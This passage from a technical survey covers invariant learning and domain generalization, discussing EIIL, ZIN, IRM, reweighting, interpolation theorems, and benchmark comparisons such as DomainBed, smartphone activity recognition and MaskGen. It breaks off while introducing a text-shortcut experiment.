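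If the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, the division that most violates the condition separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the images with mismatched backgrounds (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) in the same environment. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for pooled training and 84.6% for group DRO with the true subgroups.

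On coloured MNIST, EIIL had a test accuracy of 68.4%, slightly better than the 65.5% for IRM with the supplied environments. The supplied environments differ by only 10 percentage points in how often colour agrees with the label, while those in the ideal division differ by 100.

But EIIL works only if the reference model has learned the spurious feature. In the standard version of coloured MNIST, the pooled model relies on colour. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels from 25% to below 10%, the digit became the better predictor, so the pooled model learned the digit and EIIL failed. In that case, EIIL divides the images by whether the digit agrees with the label, which makes the digit look unstable, while colour looks invariant because it is about equally reliable in both parts.

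### Why the pooled data cannot settle the question

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can solve this problem from inputs and labels alone. They construct two processes that produce the same pooled data but have different invariant features. X₁ stands for the digit and X₂ for the colour. The table shows how often each agrees with the label in two environments of equal size. The two features' errors are independent of each other.

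| | Process 1: digit | Process 1: colour | Process 2: digit | Process 2: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Environment 2 | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The digit is invariant in the first process and the colour in the second. In both, the pooled data contain 63.75% of examples where both features agree with the label, 11.25% where only the digit does, 21.25% where only the colour does, and 3.75% where neither does. An algorithm given only the pooled data cannot tell the processes apart, so any rule it uses must select the wrong features in at least one of them. The general theorem shows that, for any distribution in which the invariant features are the direct causes of the label, one can construct another process with the same distribution but different invariant features.

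Lin and colleagues also built image datasets from both processes and tested models after the spurious relation had reversed.

| Method | Test accuracy, digit invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's success on ordinary coloured MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that the pooled model learns a spurious feature first. That may be reasonable for photographs, where backgrounds are often easier to learn than objects, but the training data alone cannot confirm it.

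Additional information can make the invariant features identifiable again. Lin and colleagues assume that each example comes with an extra variable Z, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, uses only Z to divide the examples into environments, and learns the division that makes the current features look least stable. It measures instability by how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier.

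This identifies the invariant features if no division based on Z changes their relation to the label and, for every spurious feature, at least one such division changes that feature's relation to the label. Under the paper's further assumptions, both conditions are also necessary.

The first condition rules out any Z that causes the label or is caused by it. It also rules out assigning examples to environments freely, as EIIL does, because one could then put all the examples for which a genuine feature predicts the wrong label into one environment. Peters and colleagues guard against a similar error in ICP by requiring that the outcome not affect the variable used to split the data.

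With a suitable Z, ZIN can work almost as well as a method that is given the true environments. In a simulation where a spurious feature became less reliable halfway through data collection, ZIN used only the time of each example as Z. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for pooled training and 16.8% for EIIL.

Real data rarely satisfy the conditions fully. When models were trained to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested on data from Africa, ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z but only 62.5% with climate as Z. Lin and colleagues explain that climate also helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without using either variable, so its assumption about the reference model apparently held here.

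In another test, ZIN was trained to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs where gender was spuriously correlated with smiling. Worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation to 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which smiling probably affects, so the method may tolerate some violations of its assumptions.

Even the hospital's name fails the first condition in the invented example, because a shadow means a much higher chance of disease at hospital A than at hospital B.

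## Which guarantees hold when a subgroup is small

A small subgroup can be a minority within every dataset, such as the few patients at each hospital who don't fit the usual pattern. It can also be a dataset of its own, such as the scans from one small clinic. The two cases cause different problems for methods that compare datasets.

### The same minority in every dataset

Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1 equally often, and a spurious feature Z, also 1 or −1, agrees with it for 95% of patients at each of two hospitals. For the other 5%, the relation is reversed. As Kamath and colleagues explain, IRM treats a feature as invariant if the mean of the label given that feature is the same in every environment. At both hospitals,

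$$\mathbb E[Y\mid Z=1]=0.95\cdot 1+0.05\cdot(-1)=0.90,$$

so Z counts as invariant and IRM has no reason to drop it.

Suppose there is also a genuine feature X that agrees with the label for 85% of patients, with errors independent of Z's. X and Z together are also invariant and give the lowest loss, so IRM uses both. When they disagree, Z is right 77% of the time, so the classifier always follows Z. Even with unlimited data, it gets every minority patient wrong, while a classifier based on X would get 85% of them right.

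ICP, REx and common-specific decomposition can't expose Z either, because the two hospitals have identical distributions.

If the minority's share differs between hospitals, the comparison becomes informative. The table's last column shows how many examples each hospital needs for the difference in agreement to reach two standard errors.

| Minority share | Mean of Y given Z = 1 | Examples needed per hospital |
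|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.90 and 0.90 | no number is enough |
| 5% and 6% | 0.90 and 0.88 | 4,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.90 and 0.80 | 220 |
| 5% and 20% | 0.90 and 0.60 | 37 |

If minority patients make up 5% of one hospital's patients and 20% of the other's, a sample of 37 from each includes about two minority patients at the first and seven at the second. A learner that has to check many features would need more patients, but the minority can be small if its share varies enough between hospitals. The hardest case for invariance methods is a minority that is equally rare everywhere, and adding more hospitals with the same 5% share doesn't help.

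Rebalancing can still work here if Z was recorded, since it compares subgroups within the pool instead of whole datasets. Otherwise, one would have to guess the subgroups, as in environment inference.

### A small dataset of its own

IRM adds up the average loss of each environment, so every environment counts equally. If one hospital supplies 10,000 scans and another supplies 100, each scan from the smaller hospital has 100 times the weight. This protects the smaller hospital in theory, but IRM must estimate that hospital's penalty from only 100 scans.

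The two-bit example in which the genuine bit X₁ is wrong 25% of the time shows how noisy this estimate is. With unlimited data, the right predictor, 0.5X₁, has an IRMv1 penalty of zero. With *n* examples from an environment, sampling error alone gives it an average penalty of 0.1875/*n*, which is 0.0019 for 100 examples and 0.00002 for 10,000. The pooled predictor, which relies mainly on the spurious bit, has a true penalty of 0.0018 in each environment. With 100 examples, the noise is therefore as large as the penalty used to detect the wrong predictor.

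Kamath and colleagues point out that if the IRM constraint must hold exactly, sampling error will very probably leave no useful predictor that satisfies it. To illustrate this, they slightly changed the error rates in three environments where IRM works, for example from 25% and 10% to 24.5% and 10.5%. Sampling error is typically about this large with 7,500 examples, and more than four percentage points with 100. After the change, the linear form of IRM always predicted 0. IRMv1 behaved almost as before when the penalty weight λ was small, but abruptly switched to predicting 0 when λ was large.

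So λ must be large enough to remove the spurious feature but small enough not to penalize sampling error. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the number of examples at a suitable rate, or requiring the classifier to be only approximately optimal in each environment. They describe implementing the second idea in practice as an open problem.

IRM can still have some advantage when data is limited. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compares methods on coloured MNIST with different total amounts of training data.

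| Training images | Pooled training | IRM | Model that sees only grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, IRM beat pooled training by three points, only slightly more than the variation between repeated runs. Both methods scored far below the grey-image model, so most of the shortfall came from problems they shared.

As the earlier examples of partial pooling and noisy classifiers showed, a small dataset also causes problems for split models.

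### When fitting every example rules out invariance

The results so far concern particular methods, but Wald and colleagues prove one about interpolation that holds for any method. In some settings, every linear classifier that fits all the training data by a clear margin depends heavily on the spurious feature.

In their model, the label is 1 or −1 equally often, and in environment *e* the input has the distribution

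$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_c+\theta_e\,y\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector μ_c is the genuine signal, and μ_s is a spurious signal orthogonal to it. θₑ, between −1 and 1, gives the strength and direction of the spurious relation in environment e. The training data contain N₁ examples with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ examples with a different value θ₂, so N = N₁ + N₂, and they include which dataset each example came from. The number of features d is much larger than N.

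The error of a linear classifier w in an environment with strength θ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Wald and colleagues define the robust error as the highest error for any θ from −1 to 1. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least 50%.

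A classifier has normalised margin γ if every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of more than γ times σ√d, the typical length of an input. The theorem assumes that N₁ and N₂ both exceed 65, γ is at most 1/(4√N), and

$$\theta_2>-\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}.$$

For any target error ε, there are then signal strengths, a noise level and a number of features for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

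1. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error below ε.
2. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, classifies all of them correctly with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Any classifier that a learning method produces from these data with a margin of at least γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement treats the directions of the two signals as random and unknown. Some invariant classifiers fit all the training data, including μ_c itself when ε is small enough. But the data don't contain enough information to distinguish μ_c from the many other classifiers that also fit.

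### Why memorising brings in the spurious signal

The proof first shows that a useful classifier must be a weighted sum of the training examples. The data reveal nothing about the direction of the signals outside the space that the examples span, and with many features, an arbitrary guess there has almost no overlap with either signal. So one can write

$$w=\sum_i\beta_i\,y_i\,x_i.$$

A simplified version of the second step explains the condition on θ₂. We can scale the problem so that σ²d = 1 and w has length 1. With many features, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the score of example *i* comes almost entirely from its own weight βᵢ. A margin of γ therefore requires every βᵢ to be at least about γ. Because w has length 1, the squared weights sum to at most about 1.

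Let B₁ and B₂ be the sums of the weights in the two datasets. Leaving out small terms,

$$w\cdot\mu_s\approx\|\mu_s\|^2\,(B_1+\theta_2B_2),\qquad w\cdot\mu_c\approx\|\mu_c\|^2\,(B_1+B_2).$$

Fitting the first dataset makes B₁ at least N₁γ. The second dataset can cancel this spurious contribution only if θ₂ is negative, and the limit on the squares keeps B₂ below √N₂. The second dataset therefore can't cancel it if θ₂ is greater than −N₁γ/√N₂, which is the theorem's condition apart from the constant √288. Every example the classifier memorises from the first dataset adds a little spurious signal, and a small second dataset can't offset it all.

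### How small the second dataset must be

The theorem covers every possible θ₂, including a complete reversal, if N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288. At the largest permitted margin, γ² is 1/(16N), so the condition becomes

$$N_2\le\frac{N_1^2}{4608\,N}.$$

This means at most about one example in 4,600 can come from the second dataset. Since that dataset must have more than 65 examples, the first must have over 300,000.

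With a larger second dataset, the theorem covers fewer values of θ₂ and requires a stronger spurious signal. The last column gives the required ratio of squared signal strengths, ‖μ_s‖²/‖μ_c‖², as a multiple of an unspecified constant greater than 1.

| N₁ : N₂ | Values of θ₂ covered at the largest margin | Required ratio of signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | above −0.01 | 6.7 |
| 10 : 1 | above −0.04 | 2.3 |
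| 100 : 1 | above −0.15 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 : 1 | above −0.47 | 1.1 |
| 4,610 : 1 | all | 1.1 |

For balanced datasets, the lower limit on θ₂ is exactly −1/96. The theorem therefore applies when the spurious relation is weaker or absent in the second dataset, but not when it clearly reverses there. This is expected, because if θ₂ is −1 and the datasets are the same size, weighting all examples equally cancels the spurious signal. When θ₂ is zero or more, the theorem also holds at any smaller positive margin, but the spurious signal must be stronger. At a tenth of the largest margin, the 6.7 in the first row rises to about 58.

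The result applies to every learning method that interpolates with a positive margin, but it shows only that hard settings exist. The proof uses signal strengths chosen to make the problem hard and a number of features that grows at least as fast as N². It also covers only linear classifiers. The theorem does not apply to a common benchmark design in which the spurious relation fully reverses in a minority of 5%.

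### An algorithm that avoids interpolation

The algorithm in the theorem's first statement imposes invariance only after most of the learning is complete:

1. Split each dataset in half. On the first halves, compute one classifier per dataset, w₁ and w₂, by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
2. On the second halves, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ and use the classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Make its scores match the labels as well as possible, provided that examples with label 1 have the same average score in both datasets.

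With enough data, the requirement of equal averages becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the two classifiers are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. The algorithm then sets v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, which gives 0.5μ_c, with no spurious part. Common-specific decomposition would find the same direction by removing the difference between the two classifiers.

This solution gives the first dataset a negative weight, so in the theorem's high-dimensional setting the final classifier misclassifies the examples used to train w₁. An interpolating method, which fits every training example, could not produce this solution. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it is hard to satisfy the invariance requirement just by memorising.

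The guarantee still depends on the size of the smaller dataset, N_min. For a fixed robust error, the required squared signal ‖μ_c‖² includes a term proportional to 1/√N_min, so it may be ten times as large when the smaller dataset has 100 times fewer examples. The datasets must also differ, and the simplest version of the result assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ are more than 0.1 apart.

Wald and colleagues tested this in simulations with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0. With few features, IRMv1, REx, group DRO and two other methods had a much lower robust error than pooled training. As the number of features grew, all five began to interpolate and lost their advantage. IRMv1 became almost identical to pooled training, while the two-stage algorithm remained robust.

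A separate proof helps explain what happened to IRMv1. With a logistic loss and a very weak penalty on large weights, its solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin. Both the loss and the IRMv1 penalty shrink towards zero as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, so both can be small while the model still uses the spurious feature.

An experiment on Waterbirds measured how much more often a classifier missed waterbirds on one background than on the other. The classifier used 50 to 2,500 random features computed from the features of a fixed neural network. A standard penalty on this gap reduced it until the model had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate, after which the penalty had no effect. In the two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This supports the idea that interpolation causes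 the problem, although most of the gap remained.

### Why reweighting fades during training

Reweighting also has less effect when a network interpolates its training data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the weights made little difference to the predictions as long as the network could separate the training data, even with 5% of the labels flipped. Changing the mix of training examples, rather than their weights, did affect the predictions.

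In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes with every subgroup weighted equally. As the models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that interpolate |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In the invented hospitals A and B, the texture rule leaves 300 exceptions to memorise and the shadow rule leaves 400, so a model with this tendency uses the texture. Reweighting makes some exceptions more important but doesn't change their number. Undersampling to 100 scans per subgroup leaves the texture rule with 200 exceptions and the shadow rule with 80, so this tendency now favours the shadow. In the simulations,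 larger models did no harm when the subgroups were the same size or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

The form of the loss gives another reason. For an example with a high score s, meaning that the model classifies it correctly and confidently, the logistic loss is approximately e⁻ˢ. A weight of 19 changes this to

$$19\,e^{-s}=e^{-(s-2.94)}.$$

The weight therefore acts like a requirement that minority scores be 2.94 higher than majority scores. This matters when typical scores are around 3. But a model that already fits every example can keep reducing its loss by enlarging all its scores, and when they reach 300, an extra 2.94 is only about 1%. *Importance Tempering* (2022) summarises similar theoretical results, in which models trained with weighted cross-entropy approach the largest-margin classifier regardless of the weights.

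Early stopping and strong regularisation help because they keep the scores small. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed that stronger regularisation lowers worst-group error in large models, but it raises average error somewhat.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied early training in a network that learned four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting the loss, the network learned to tell the large classes apart by step 40, large from small by step 150, and the small classes from each other only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70.

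In the simplified model, the time a network needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the training labels. If large classes have R times as many examples as small ones, the network learns to separate the large classes from each other about √R times faster than the small ones, or 3.2 times faster for R = 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the speeds equal. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the weights affect only how soon the network learns each distinction. This analysis covers rare classes, and a minority within a class may behave differently.

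Stopping early can also have the opposite effect if the model learns the shortcut first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this happens in a case where the label depends on whether two features match, which makes the genuine relation hard to learn. The result covers ordinary training without subgroup weights and requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows.

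Changing the loss can preserve some of the effect of the weights. If the loss falls as 1/s², where s is the score, instead of exponentially, an example with a weight of 19 needs a score √19 ≈ 4.4 times as high to have the same loss as an unweighted example. This ratio stays the same however large the scores become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested a loss of this type on a subset of CelebA.

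| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reweighting | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Slowly decaying loss with larger weights | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Undersampling | 82.3% | 72.1% |

The new loss recovered about a third of the gap to undersampling, whose worst-group result has a standard error of 8.6 points.

Weighting by group size may also increase the majority's error. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) studies interpolating classifiers that do respond to the weights. With d features and n₋ minority examples, weights based on group size bring both groups' errors to zero if the squared signal strength is at least of order d/n₋. Equal weights can require a far stronger signal to bring the minority's error to zero, but they give the lowest majority error.

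### A recent bound for small samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, offers a guarantee that is meant to hold for small datasets in general. Suppose there are E training datasets with N examples each, and the loss is between 0 and M. With probability 1 − δ, the average loss on new datasets is supposed to exceed the training loss by at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d.$$

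Here β is the most that the model's average training loss can change if another dataset replaces one of the E datasets, and d̄ is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and new distributions. Zheng argues that strong regularisation makes β small and learning from small samples therefore reliable.

Regularisation and extra training data do not reduce the second term. If a spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of training examples but only 5% of new ones, d̄ is at least 0.70 and the second term is about 2M, twice the largest possible loss. Even if agreement falls only to 50%, the term is slightly above M. The bound is therefore uninformative when a strong spurious relation disappears or reverses. It also covers only average loss, so a model with an average error of 5% could be wrong about everyone in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data.

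The first term is not valid either. The proof bounds the chance of a deviation of ENε, but presents the result as a bound for a deviation of ε, which is far smaller. A fixed classifier that is wrong half the time is a counterexample. With ten datasets of 100 examples, replacing one dataset changes the classifier's average error by at most 0.1, so β = 0.1. The theorem then implies at most a 5% chance that the classifier's measured error is 0.39 percentage points or more above its true error, but the actual chance is about 40%.

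### Guarantees and assumptions

The last two columns of this table show what happens when every dataset contains the same small minority and when one dataset is small.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Same minority everywhere | One small dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Recovers the invariant linear relation | Unlimited data; spurious correlations cancel in the pool | Learns the majority's relation | Dataset has little influence |
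| Common-specific decomposition | Shared part contains no spurious direction | Dataset classifiers known exactly; more datasets than spurious directions; genuine relation constant | Spurious relation stays in the shared part | Noisy classifier distorts the shared part |
| ICP | At least a 95% chance of reporting no variable outside the invariant set | Linear model; same noise distribution in every dataset | Reports nothing if the datasets are identical | Guarantee holds, but the tests detect less |
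| Exact IRM | Recovers the best invariant predictor | Unlimited data; linear features; more datasets than spurious features | Keeps the spurious relation | Sampling error can leave no useful solution |
| EILLS | Recovers the invariant linear relation, with an error bound for finite data | Coefficients differ between datasets for every set containing a spurious variable | Assumption fails | Less reliable estimate of the penalty |
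| Reweighting | Removes the correlation between label and recorded attribute | Subgroup labels | Works until the model interpolates | Same, if the dataset is treated as a subgroup |
| Undersampling | Same as reweighting | Subgroup labels | Still works, but discards most of the data | Same, if the dataset is treated as a subgroup |
| Group DRO | Lowest possible loss on the worst subgroup | Subgroup labels; enough data to measure each loss | Has nothing to prioritise once every training loss is near zero | Same, if the dataset is treated as a subgroup |
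| Two-stage algorithm of Wald and colleagues | Robust error below a chosen level with finite data | Gaussian model; two datasets that differ; strong enough signals | Cannot identify the spurious signal | Needs a stronger genuine signal |

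## How the methods compare on real data

Researchers can't fully check the assumptions behind these guarantees on real data, so they test the methods directly. They train on several datasets and measure accuracy on another dataset that they held out. In most of these tests, no method reliably beats well-tuned pooled training. The clearest exceptions are tests in which researchers added a spurious correlation to the training data and reversed it in the test data.

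### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for this problem, but they had used different data, networks and tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven image collections. Each collection has several environments, such as the four styles of picture in PACS. They compared pooled training with eight other algorithms, using the same network and image augmentation for all of them within each collection. They left out each environment in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

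"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" also argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Tuning IRM's penalty weight λ on the test environment, for example, uses information nobody would have in practice. The paper therefore reports DomainBed results for three selection rules. The table shows average accuracy over the seven collections.

| Data for choosing the settings | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO | Best algorithm |
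|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both push the features to have similar distributions in every environment. Under each model-selection rule, no algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point on average. Pooled training also beat the best published result on four collections, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same techniques might improve other methods. Some earlier gains may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak baseline.

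Colored MNIST shows how much the selection rule matters. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and pooled training 52.0%. Choosing settings on the test environment raised these scores to 70.2% and 58.5%. When the environment with reversed colours is the test, colour predicts the label correctly for about 85% of the training images, and the digit for only 75%. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on such images therefore favours models that rely on colour, whatever the algorithm. Leaving out one training environment at a time doesn't help here, because colour predicts the label well in both. IRM's small lead in the last row of the table comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, it was 1.8 points behind pooled training.

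Group DRO treated each environment as a subgroup in these tests. The results therefore say little about its use with a recorded spurious attribute.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) includes a later comparison on the five collections without handwritten digits. Pooled training averaged 63.3%, IRM 61.6% and group DRO 60.9%. Most of the gap between IRM and pooled training comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and pooled training 40.9%. CORAL had the highest average, 64.6%, and beat pooled training on all five collections, though by only 0.6 to 2.2 points.

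Larger gains can shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs from four locations, the method IB-ERM has a published accuracy of 56.4%, about ten points above the usual 46.1% for pooled training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of both, in which IB-ERM reached 50.3% and pooled training 49.0%.

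### Phone sensors

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 410,400 training runs. The task is to identify a person's activity, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, from three seconds of motion data. The researchers left out one of six datasets in one set of tests and one of four phone positions on the body in the other, where the people and the device stayed the same.

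The researchers varied the network, its initial parameters, the changes made to its architecture, and the training objective. They kept the preprocessing and the number of training steps the same, and chose settings and stopping points using only the training environments. Every batch contained the same number of examples from each training environment, so even the pooled baseline weighted small and large datasets equally.

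None of the 12 alternative objectives was significantly better than pooled training overall. On new datasets, several were significantly worse. The best was ERM++, a refinement of pooled training that averages parameters during training, but its gain of 0.8 points was not significant. CORAL's lead on images did not carry over to these data. Across all settings tried, group DRO beat pooled training in 40% of runs, and REx did so in 34%. The study did not include IRM.

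Changing the network helped more. DDG, which adapts the network's filters to each input, significantly raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. Combining it with ERM++ raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.5%, and the best combination for new body positions raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.5%. These are the best of 260 combinations ranked by test accuracy, so the gain from a combination chosen in advance would probably be smaller. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports a similar pattern on PACS, with 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for pooled training and up to 87.3% for mixture-of-experts networks.

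Choosing a model without data from the test environment was again difficult. Napoli and Borin looked at the ten best combinations that changed the objective, the initial parameters and the architecture together. These gained 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 on new body positions with stopping points chosen on the training environments, and 4.3 and 7.6 with stopping points chosen by test accuracy. Part of the difference may come from picking the best of 100 checkpoints on the test data, but it still suggests that better selection rules could matter as much as better objectives.

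### Video, sound and machine faults

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared pooled training with eight specialised methods for data that combine several types of signal, such as video and sound. They varied the method, the task and the combination of signals, and kept the data splits, optimiser, tuning procedure and selection rule the same for every method. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks from six datasets. The last column below shows the results of a model trained on the test environment itself, as an estimate of what is achievable.

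| Task | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

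Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods improve results only marginally and that none is best on every dataset. For example, the method that ranked first on the kitchen data ranked last on motor faults, behind pooled training.

The benchmark's results support a slightly more favourable view. Across ten average accuracies for models trained on several environments, three of the eight methods beat pooled training every time. One of these, JAT, trains the network so that its features don't reveal which environment an example came from, and it gained 0.5 to 4.1 points. Another, MOOSA, adds training tasks that need no labels, such as predicting one signal from another, and gained 1.0 to 8.3 points. Eight of the ten averages come from the same two video datasets, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate successes. The benchmark did not include IRM or group DRO.

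### When stable features are not enough

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, question the goal of invariant learning itself. Suppose the features X_s have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between the raw image X_u and the label varies. If the image contains any additional information about the label in environment *e*, then

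$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s),$$

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. A model that uses only stable features therefore can't match the best model for that environment.

However, the inequality compares the stable model with models fitted to each environment separately. In Colored MNIST, a classifier fitted to the reversed relation between colour and label can be 90% accurate, while one that relies on colour and learned the original relation is 10% accurate. So although the result shows that discarding unstable features reduces performance relative to the separately fitted models, it does not show that keeping them will help in a new environment.

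The proposed method, MaskGen, outlines organs and tumours in 3D scans. It uses both the raw image and features from anatomix, a foundation model trained on synthetic scans so that its features would change little between scanners. The anatomix parameters stay fixed. During training, MaskGen randomly hides some of the input channels so that the network cannot rely on the raw image alone.

Diaz and colleagues tested MaskGen on six datasets, varying the type of shift between training and test data. The pooled baseline used the same kind of network, training routine and augmentation as MaskGen. They also fine-tuned anatomix, training its parameters further on the task. The table shows Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

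| Change between training and test data | Pooled training | Fine-tuned anatomix | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen, different imaging phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

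Fine-tuning anatomix did worse than ordinary pooled training on four of the six datasets. Starting from stable features evidently does not keep a model stable, because further training on the pooled loss can make it rely on whatever predicts best in the training data. Using the anatomix features without the raw image did worse than MaskGen, by 0.5 to 5.9 points on validation data.

MaskGen's advantage was largest when the type of image changed and small when only the hospital changed. But with five training patients instead of the full prostate dataset, MaskGen scored 64.2 and pooled training scored 27.8. Diaz and colleagues did not include IRM or group DRO as baselines, partly because they wanted methods that work without a record of each scan's source.

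### What the benchmarks leave out

Supporters of invariant learning can reply that these benchmarks don't test the problem IRM was meant to solve, a spurious relation that weakens or reverses at test time. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed collections contain no explicit spurious correlation of this kind. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) observes that in standard benchmarks, environment-specific features don't correlate with the classes. Dogs are as common among sketches as among photos, for example, so knowing the style doesn't help to identify the animal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a similar point when they introduced DomainBed.

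Eastwood and colleagues add that the five image collections in their table have only four or six environments each, too few to measure whether a method does much better in the worst tenth of environments. They therefore also used iWildCam, which has animal photographs from 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing. The table shows the loss over the test cameras, so lower is better. The last row shows their own method, EQRM, which minimises a chosen quantile of the losses instead of their average.

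| Method | Average loss | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, 99th percentile | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM had a lower average loss than pooled training and cut the loss at the worst camera by a third. On a dataset of molecules, its average loss was slightly higher than pooled training's (0.053 against 0.051), but its worst loss was less than half as large, a benefit that doesn't show up in the average. IRM didn't have this worst-case benefit on the camera data, where it did better than pooled training at the 90th percentile but much worse at the worst camera.

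The objection about missing spurious relations is stronger. A benchmark without them can show that invariant learning doesn't improve accuracy under ordinary changes of style or location, but not that it fails to remove shortcuts. The chest X-ray and robot studies found such shortcuts in real pooled data, but they did not test IRM.

### IRM on constructed text shortcuts

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM in the situation it was meant for. They added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways. They inserted a word that depended on the label, inserted a word affected by the same hidden cause as the label, or selected examples in which an existing feature of the text tended to agree with the label.

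The two training environments differed in the strength of the shortcut. For the first and third types, for instance, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the shortcut was reversed. Pooled training and IRM both trained the same linear classifier on the output of the same fixed text encoder, DistilBERT, so they differed only in their objective.

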